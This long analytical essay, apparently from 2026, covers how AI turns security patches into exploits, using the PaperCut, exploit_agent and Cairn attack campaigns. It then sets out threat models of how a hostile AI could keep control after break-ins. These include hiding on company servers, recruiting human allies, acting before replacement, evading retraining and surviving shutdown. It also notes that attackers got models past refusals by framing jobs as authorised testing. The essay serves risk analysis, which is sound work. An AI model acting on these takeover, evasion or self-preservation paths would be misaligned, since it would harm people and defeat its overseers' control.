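A software fix usually shows attackers where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one and see what changed. Writing a working exploit from that comparison used to take scarce expertise, which gave users some time to install the fix.

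Anthropic tested how much of that protection remains. Working alone, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits when their safeguards were off.

Open-weight models can do this too. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. Only the software's maker can close this part of the gap, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, because users can't install an update that hasn't shipped. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who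 update slowly, but the changed code is still public.

Software makers that use AI to find more flaws also publish more fixes, and attackers can study each fix to learn about the flaw it repairs. Mozilla's 423 fixes in a month made Firefox safer for people who updated it, but increased the risk to anyone still running an old copy.

Google's figures may already show some of this. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that, by Google's count, newly disclosed flaws and attacks using them both almost doubled from January to August 2026. Zero-days rose more slowly, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, although there were 22 in August alone. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, 2026 would end with about 132.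 These counts include only the attacks that somebody noticed, so better detection could account for part of the increase.

A faster attacker gains most when defenders keep to their old schedule. Suppose defenders patch half of the still-vulnerable machines each week. If attackers need four weeks to build an exploit, about 6 percent of the machines are still exposed when they finish, compared with 67 percent if they need four days. To get back to 6 percent, defenders would have to patch half of the remaining machines every day.

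### Three cases from 2026

PaperCut makes software that organisations use to manage their printers. On 27 August 2026 it published a security advisory about two flaws that together let an outsider take over the server running the software. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day.

GreyNoise's *AI Orchestrated Campaign Against PaperCut NG/MF* (2026) describes an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, who began with an empty workspace on 31 August. The attacker used AI to develop exploits and rehearsed them on a private imitation of a victim's network. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real organisation for the first time, and about two hours later had full control of its network.

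The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the following afternoon they had compromised at least 440 installations, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

Few of these break-ins gave the attacker full control of the network. GreyNoise saw credentials stolen from 280 of the 440 installations, but full control at only 12 organisations, or about 3 percent. The attacker may have been able to do more, because it hadn't followed up many of its successes. Where it took full control, it did so in between 5 and 144 minutes. A web firewall stopped it at least once, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps.

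The agents didn't fully follow the attacker's instructions, either. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, yet about 20 of the compromised installations were in countries on the list, including China, Brazil and South Africa. GreyNoise doesn't know why.

The campaign is weak evidence that a small capability gap decides contests. The agents ran on a model from DeepSeek, whose V4-Pro was one of the open models that AISI found to be months behind the frontier. The campaign's victims lost because they hadn't installed a fix that was four or five days old. A better AI would have helped them only if it had got the fix installed.

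The second case involves less human direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026) reports that Google found a system it calls exploit_agent on a server left open to the internet. The system uses several language models. It compares popular web applications before and after security fixes, works out what changed, writes an exploit and launches it against sites that still run the old version, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Google said it had not previously seen attackers automate the whole process.

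The server also held data stolen from victims. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google didn't say how many victims there were or establish that the system's own exploits were used to steal the data. The discovery shows that somebody built and ran such a system, but its success rate is unknown.

Google also found that attackers using these tools give up stealth for speed. The tools generate a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, and the models sometimes hallucinate details or targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects the tools to become stealthier, and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

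For now, noisy attacks should raise the chance of detection at each step. But the calculation that a defender catches 79 percent of intrusions assumes that the defender removes the intruder as soon as it notices something. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned about a different AI hacking kit, ARTEX, which let some attackers go from choosing a target to having administrator powers in less than three hours. The FBI says ARTEX is noisy enough to set off alarms but leaves defenders little time to organise a response. A defender who reads the alarm the next morning is too late to stop an intruder who needs 5 minutes, or even 144.

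In the third case, one person or a small team used an open-source AI framework called Cairn against at least 19 organisations in August and September. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports findings by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team. The attackers gained access to or took data from 10 of the organisations, often after typing little more than a domain name and a one-line goal. Individual operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The attackers used Chinese models, none of which refused, because every job was presented as authorised testing.

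Unit 42 thinks AI had increased the volume of the attacks but not their complexity, because the flaws were familiar. In the formula for many targets, AI had raised n, the number of targets, more than p, the chance of success at each. An attacker with a 5 percent chance at each target will usually fail with time for only one, but has a 62 percent chance of at least one success with time for 19. The Cairn attackers did have some human help, since somebody had already gathered shared passwords and other details for at least one target.

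### What defenders actually install

Even if AI can make software secure, some organisations may not use the secure versions. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organisations, such as the largest technology companies, from trailing-edge ones that rely on old software and have few security staff. A company like Google may soon have teams of AI agents checking all the software it depends on, but most companies aren't in that position.

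A British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Even a two-week update policy might not have stopped the PaperCut attacker, who began breaking in four days after the advisory. India's cybersecurity agency now asks organisations, where feasible, to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours if attackers are known to be exploiting them.

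This neglect may have been rational. Murphy and Stone argue that skilled attackers were scarce, so a badly protected company with little to steal could reasonably expect them to leave it alone. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour and has a 1 percent chance of earning $100,000. The expected return is $1,000, which is less than the cost, so a criminal won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $50, the same attack becomes worthwhile even though the company is no easier to break into.

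Fear of arrest has also held criminals back, and investigators have often identified them by human habits such as reusing the same malicious code. An AI acting for itself wouldn't fear prison. It also might not need a profit, since a poorly protected company's computers could be useful to it even if they held nothing worth selling.

Some machines never receive a fix. Cyberattacks in October 2026 disrupted refrigeration systems at French supermarkets, about 700 of them according to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window*. The manufacturer Danfoss said that most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer got patches. The article argues that organisations should prepare for the period before a repair is possible by limiting remote access, agreeing emergency restrictions in advance and ensuring they can restore their systems. These measures don't depend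 on patching a flaw before attackers exploit it, so they are attractive for organisations that probably can't patch in time.

Defenders who are slow to update face current attackers with old tools. If defences became outdated as fast as AI's hacking skill has been growing, a company with protection a year out of date would face an attacker about 4.3 times as capable as the one its protection was designed to stop. The analogy is rough, because a good firewall doesn't lose three-quarters of its value in a year, but it suggests that the delay in installing defences can matter more than the lag between open and closed models.

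### Whether AI helps both sides equally

Barak responds to worries about hacking by arguing that defenders will have AI too. In the discussion under his and Edelman's essay, he told Vanessa Kosoy that hacking is fairly well specified. People catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and anyone can check whether an exploit works, so developers can train short-term AI to find flaws and humans can use it to defend themselves.

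Kosoy conceded that hacking was a poor example but still defended the broader objection that many short-term goals are hard to specify. Writing a complete formal specification for realistic software would take an enormous effort, and a proof that assumes perfect hardware gives no protection against an attack on the hardware. The problem is worse in other fields, since it isn't clear how anyone could verify that a biological security measure has no vulnerabilities.

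Barak replied that his argument didn't need formal verification. He expected attackers and defenders to keep competing as they do today, with both using AI to look for zero-days. AI would make both more powerful without necessarily shifting the balance between them. Kosoy answered that the balance hadn't been the point. People who can't specify what they want from a short-term AI, Kosoy argued, can't easily use it to make themselves as capable as a system that has no such difficulty. Kosoy also thought that a large enough gap in talent could produce very lopsided outcomes.

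*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that bears on both positions. Teams of AI agents played 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Each team received an identical computer with security flaws. One agent on each team tried to repair the team's own computer while the other tried to break into the opponent's. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, so there was no capability gap. The defenders had administrator passwords for their own machines, while the attackers had only their target's address.

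| Outcome | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and the attacker never got in | 15.2% |

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders repaired flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. But the difference was not statistically significant under either of two stricter standards for repairs, one of which counted only those that left the computer fully working.

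This result doesn't prove that the two sides were equal. With 46 teams, the gap between the attackers' 28.3 percent and the defenders' 15.2 percent is compatible with anything from a slight advantage for defenders to a lead of almost 30 percentage points for attackers. The strictest standard is also harsh on defenders, because it counts a team as failing if it repaired nothing, even when no attack on it succeeded. In 72 percent of cases the attacker never got in, and 12 of the 23 matches were draws. Some of the researchers worked for Alias Robotics, which developed the framework that ran the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 was also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

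Still, the drop from 54.3 to 23.9 percent fits Kosoy's objection quite well. Repairing a flaw is easy to specify as a goal, but keeping a computer secure without breaking anything people use is harder. In more than half of the cases where the defender repaired something, the computer did not stay fully available. An attacker doesn't have to keep the computer working. The risk of breaking something may also be partly why real organisations test updates before installing them, which takes time.

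Narayanan and Kapoor also hope that AI will help defenders, and want software makers to use it to find flaws before attackers do. Firefox is a good example. This approach doesn't depend on keeping capable models away from criminals, which, judging by GLM-5.3, is possible for only a few months at a time. But it does depend on users installing the fixes, and PaperCut's maker had already released one when the attacks began.

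The evidence from 2026 suggests Barak is right that AI has strengthened both sides and that well-equipped defenders can benefit as much as attackers. It gives less support to his hope that the balance is unchanged for everyone else. Attackers can automate nearly every step from a published fix to a break-in, while defenders can automate finding the flaw and writing the fix, but the fix then has to wait for a maintenance window or for someone to replace a machine that no longer gets updates.

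The head start from early access might also disappear in an AI takeover. The six-to-seven-month lag reported by Epoch AI protects defenders because criminals have the weaker models. A hostile AI could be the most capable model, and people might not trust other copies of it to help them. They would then have to rely on an older model, which could leave them six months behind the AI. More computing power could make up for some of that gap, as it did in Lyptus's tests. The company that built the AI would also own the machines it ran on, an advantage that none of PaperCut's customers had over their attacker.

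## From breaking in to lasting control

The attacker who exploited PaperCut's flaws took full control of some networks within minutes, but the owners could end that control by disconnecting their servers and reinstalling the software. A takeover has to last, and the reply to Barak and Edelman assumes that people would be unable to correct or remove an AI that had exploited enough weak points. Defenders of the reply have said much less about how break-ins would lead to lasting control than about the break-ins themselves.

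An AI that has broken into computers must still solve four problems to gain lasting control. It has to keep its access after people discover it and start wiping machines and changing passwords. It needs electricity and specialised chips, and eventually replacements for chips that fail. It needs robots, or people who are willing, deceived or afraid, to guard the buildings, repair electrical transformers and deliver spare parts. And it has to survive the human response, which could include cutting the power to data centres, shutting down networks or bombing buildings.

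Solving one of these problems can make another worse. An AI that crippled the economy to weaken its opponents would also cut off its own electricity and spare parts. If it kept the economy running instead, people would still have the means to fight back.

### How the requirements multiply

Suppose a takeover requires an AI to capture ten independent systems, such as the military networks of ten countries. If it has a 90 percent chance of capturing each one, its chance of capturing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With a 99 percent chance at each, its chance of capturing all ten rises to about 90 percent, but its chance of capturing a hundred such systems would be only 37 percent. Each extra target makes success less likely for an attacker who needs them all, though it would help one who needs only a single breach.

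Raising the success rate per system from 90 to 99 percent may be easy, though. If the AI can try each system twice, and the second try is independent of the first, it fails at a given system only 1 percent of the time. So the AI's need to succeed at many systems protects people mainly where a failed attempt warns them.

Alternative routes help the AI in the same way. If it has one route to solving each of the four problems, and each route works half the time, it solves all four about 6 percent of the time. With three independent routes to each, it solves all four 59 percent of the time.

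Control also has to continue from year to year. If people have a 5 percent chance each year of regaining control, the AI keeps it for 20 years with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. That chance might fall as the AI consolidated its position, but it would have to fall a long way. (The plotters in the coup data only had to hold on for seven days.)

These calculations mostly assume that break-ins are independent, but computer systems often share software. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of ten networks. If the networks have nothing in common, it gets into all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If they all run the same program, and the attacker's only way in is a flaw in that program, it gets into all ten 10 percent of the time. Even a 1 percent chance of finding such a flaw would make breaking into all ten 100 million times as likely as if the networks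 were independent.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 showed how widely a shared failure can spread. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Microsoft estimated that this was less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online within a week.

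Shared software also lets one fix protect everyone, and some requirements for lasting control don't depend on it. A flaw in an operating system might open the networks of ten armies, but it wouldn't produce new chips or persuade soldiers to guard a data centre. Shared flaws therefore weaken the protection against widespread access much more than the protection against lasting control.

### Recovering from real attacks

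In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months. They also sabotaged equipment that the operators needed for recovery and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the power cuts. Staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours, but the control centres were still not fully working more than two months later. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off power equal to about a fifth of Kyiv's consumption for a little over an hour.

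NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, did far more damage. It reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software and then wiped computers around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its entire computer network and put its own losses at $250 million to $300 million. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that business volume had fallen by only 20 percent because people did so much by hand. Maersk was also lucky to recover essential network data from one surviving machine in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018).

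In both countries' worst cases the attackers caused serious damage without gaining lasting control of what they had damaged. To keep control, an attacker has to retake systems as fast as people restore them. If people need d days to restore a system, and it then stays clean for u days before the attacker retakes it, the attacker holds it for a share of the time equal to

d / (d + u)

If defenders take ten days to restore a system, as Maersk did, an attacker would have to retake it within about 27 hours of each restoration, on average, to hold it 90 percent of the time. If they take six hours, the attacker has 40 minutes. An AI might be that fast, but only if the defenders kept leaving it a way back in.

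These recoveries are only moderately reassuring, because the attackers do not seem to have wanted to govern anything. They also left most of the world intact, so Maersk could buy new computers from suppliers that NotPetya had not hit. An AI that attacked many countries at once could slow everyone's recovery, and it could attack the repair work too. Ukraine's electricity companies had breakers that people could operate by hand, but a company without manual controls would have had to repair its computers before restoring power.

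### Capability and power

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor treat breaking in and gaining control as separate matters. They distinguish an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power, which they define as the ability to modify its environment. The feared outcome is that growing capability gives AI systems more and more power, which leads to a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably keep growing, but they think people should stop it from turning into power. Those who expect superintelligence mostly assume that this will fail and try to give powerful AI the right goals.

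Their main reason for optimism is that organisations grant power gradually. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions. For systems that get more responsibility, they recommend familiar controls. An AI should have access only to what its task requires, and automatic cut-offs should stop it when it crosses a safety threshold.

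An exploit gives an AI power that nobody granted it, so limiting its permissions does little good if it can break the software that enforces the limits. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening the defences around the model, from critical infrastructure to ordinary cybersecurity, and using AI to detect deception. They worry more about concentrated power. They grant that a misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause catastrophic data loss, and they favour decentralisation. But decentralising ownership isn't enough, because ten companies that all use the same model would still share its flaws.

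The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that people will be cautious about handing power to AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. It cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI developers.

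It also compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals but not from an adversary that skilled and determined. Intelligence agencies facing such opponents worry about their own staff's loyalty, however good their computer security is. The AI Futures Project thinks controls like Narayanan and Kapoor's are valuable while AI is near human level, but expects them to fail later.

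Officials' frequent use of AI is poor evidence that AI has power over them, since they can ignore its advice. The military contracts are a bigger problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Their essay excludes military AI, but a takeover requires physical force, among other things, and an army might eventually give an AI direct control over some of its force.

### Large numbers and smaller advantages

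In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could overpower humanity without being cleverer than people. He imagines AI systems that can do roughly any intellectual work a remote human worker can. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first one could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and they could earn money to rent more computers.

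Karnofsky agrees that switching off the computers would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks they could find property where people could not easily shut them down. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could recruit more people, make money and develop or build weapons. They could also wait until they had a real chance of winning together, rather than launch isolated, doomed attacks, as people often do before a revolution.

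None of this requires superhuman strategy, but it does require the AIs to co-operate against people. Karnofsky assumes that they would and leaves the reasons to other essays. The argument is strongest if even the AIs that people rely on for defence turn against them, because people would then lose the powerful short-term AI that Barak and Edelman assume they would have. If most of the copies stayed loyal, their numbers would help humanity.

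A large population of AI copies also needs hardware to run on. Hundreds of millions of copies in a few data centres are easier to cut off than the same number of people spread around the world, and the company that owns the data centres controls their electricity. So Karnofsky's argument makes it plausible that AIs could do the work of a takeover, but it is weakest for the period before they have a safe place to do it.

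In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018), Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. He called it a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not enough to dominate it. An AI might use such an advantage even if it would prefer to wait for a better one. For example, an AI that expects people to replace it next month loses little by making an attempt with only a 5 percent chance of success.

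Sotala is right that catastrophe requires less than dominance. NotPetya's makers could not have run Maersk, but they did it enormous harm, and a much more capable attacker could kill large numbers of people without governing the survivors. This is a reason to fear failed takeovers as well as successful ones, but it doesn't show that a major advantage would be enough for lasting control. The damage, or the threat of more, might still help the AI gain that control, as the epidemic in the Inca empire helped Pizarro.

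### A single blow, many steps or slow accumulation

If an AI tried to take over in a single fast attack, it would have to predict human reactions for only a few hours or days, such as whether soldiers would obey orders and whether operators would cut the power in time. But it couldn't rehearse the attack on a copy of the world's governments, and it would have to meet every requirement at once. It would also need electricity and hardware that would survive the attack.

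Recent warnings often seem to be about something this fast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, by then a member of OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or a government would be overthrown. Mother Jones notes that the view that a government might be overthrown so soon was an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover. Cotra expected that AI systems emerging from a feedback loop of self-improvement would quickly develop new weapons and overpower civilisation very easily. Her prediction relies on a vast lead in technology research, so it differs from the argument about exploits.

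An AI that proceeded step by step would have to predict how people would react to its next step, but it could then see what they did and correct its plan before taking another. This is feedback control, like nudging a pinball back onto its path, but some errors in a conflict are much harder to correct. For example, an AI couldn't make people forget that it had attacked them.

The incidents during testing in 2026 give a small example of how people respond to such warnings. The models that caused them were not trying to take over, but because of the incidents, any later model that was trying to would have faced stricter conditions at AISI. However, AISI soon resumed most of its tests.

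A slow takeover would raise less alarm. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an open takeover by superintelligence, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society. Narayanan and Kapoor find this distinction useful but doubt that accumulative risks would threaten humanity's existence. In a slow takeover, people would keep giving AI systems more responsibility because each transfer was useful. At each stage, an AI would only have to make the easy prediction that people would find it helpful.

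A scheming AI would have difficulty lasting long enough to benefit. In 2026 alone OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so a model with a ten-year plan should expect its developer to retrain or replace it many times. It would need either to escape or to ensure that later models shared its goals. If no goal persisted across models, people might still gradually lose control to AI systems in general without any AI having planned it.

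So an AI that chains short steps still needs some longer-range forecasting. At every step it has to judge whether its actions so far will provoke a response it can't survive, which may not become clear for months. This is a much narrower task than predicting a whole society well enough to compare ten-year strategies. A crude rule, such as gaining resources where nobody objects, might also work in many possible futures. The reply to Barak and Edelman therefore still holds, but the AI must either avoid a united human response or become strong enough to withstand one before it comes.

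### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence on whether AI agents can sustain long projects. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, and AI usually finishes much faster. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

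METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

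| Model | Length of task at 50 percent success |
|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn 2026) | About a work week |

METR changed its set of tasks during this period, so the rows are not strictly comparable, and the individual estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. As of a January update to its task set, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,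 though the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

If the horizon is 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028. One of the measure's creators, writing for METR (2026), warned against reading much into horizons of months or years. All the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length require people to work together.

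A campaign against opponents would differ from these tasks in other ways. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. The original tasks involved no other agents to co-operate or compete with, and few had penalties for mistakes. An AI trying to take power would constantly face both other agents and penalties for mistakes.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for this purpose. Marcus makes the same objection to the measure in general in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. An agent with a one-week horizon would almost always fail a campaign of ten week-long tasks with no second attempts, like the earlier ten-step plan. Even at 80 percent per task, it would succeed only 11 percent of the time. METR can't yet measure the horizon at 99 percent success, because that would take hundreds of very varied tasks of each length.

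METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could split the problems. Breaking into 1,000 poorly protected companies is largely work of this kind, so an AI with a short time horizon can do it with enough copies. Keeping control is harder to divide, since what the AI should do in one country on Friday may depend on how another country responded on Thursday.

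The November update also included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its staff's work and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

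Records from inside AI companies support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Performance on real work is therefore catching up quickly, but the agents still fail more often than they succeed at tasks of these lengths.

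The gap is wider at higher reliability. For real tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview had the same success rate on tasks of about four hours. Some of the difference comes from how people estimate the times, because an expert who already knows a project works much faster than the newcomers METR uses for comparison. Naam thinks this explains only part of the gap.

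These figures suggest that the agents of late 2026 were a long way from running a takeover on their own, although they were already good at parts of it. They don't show how long that will remain true. The companies' strongest unreleased models may do better, and the horizon has been growing fast. The figures also don't show how an agent would perform against people who spent weeks trying to stop it. Balassone and colleagues' contests between attackers and defenders lasted only minutes, and AISI's Zero Energy network had no active defenders.
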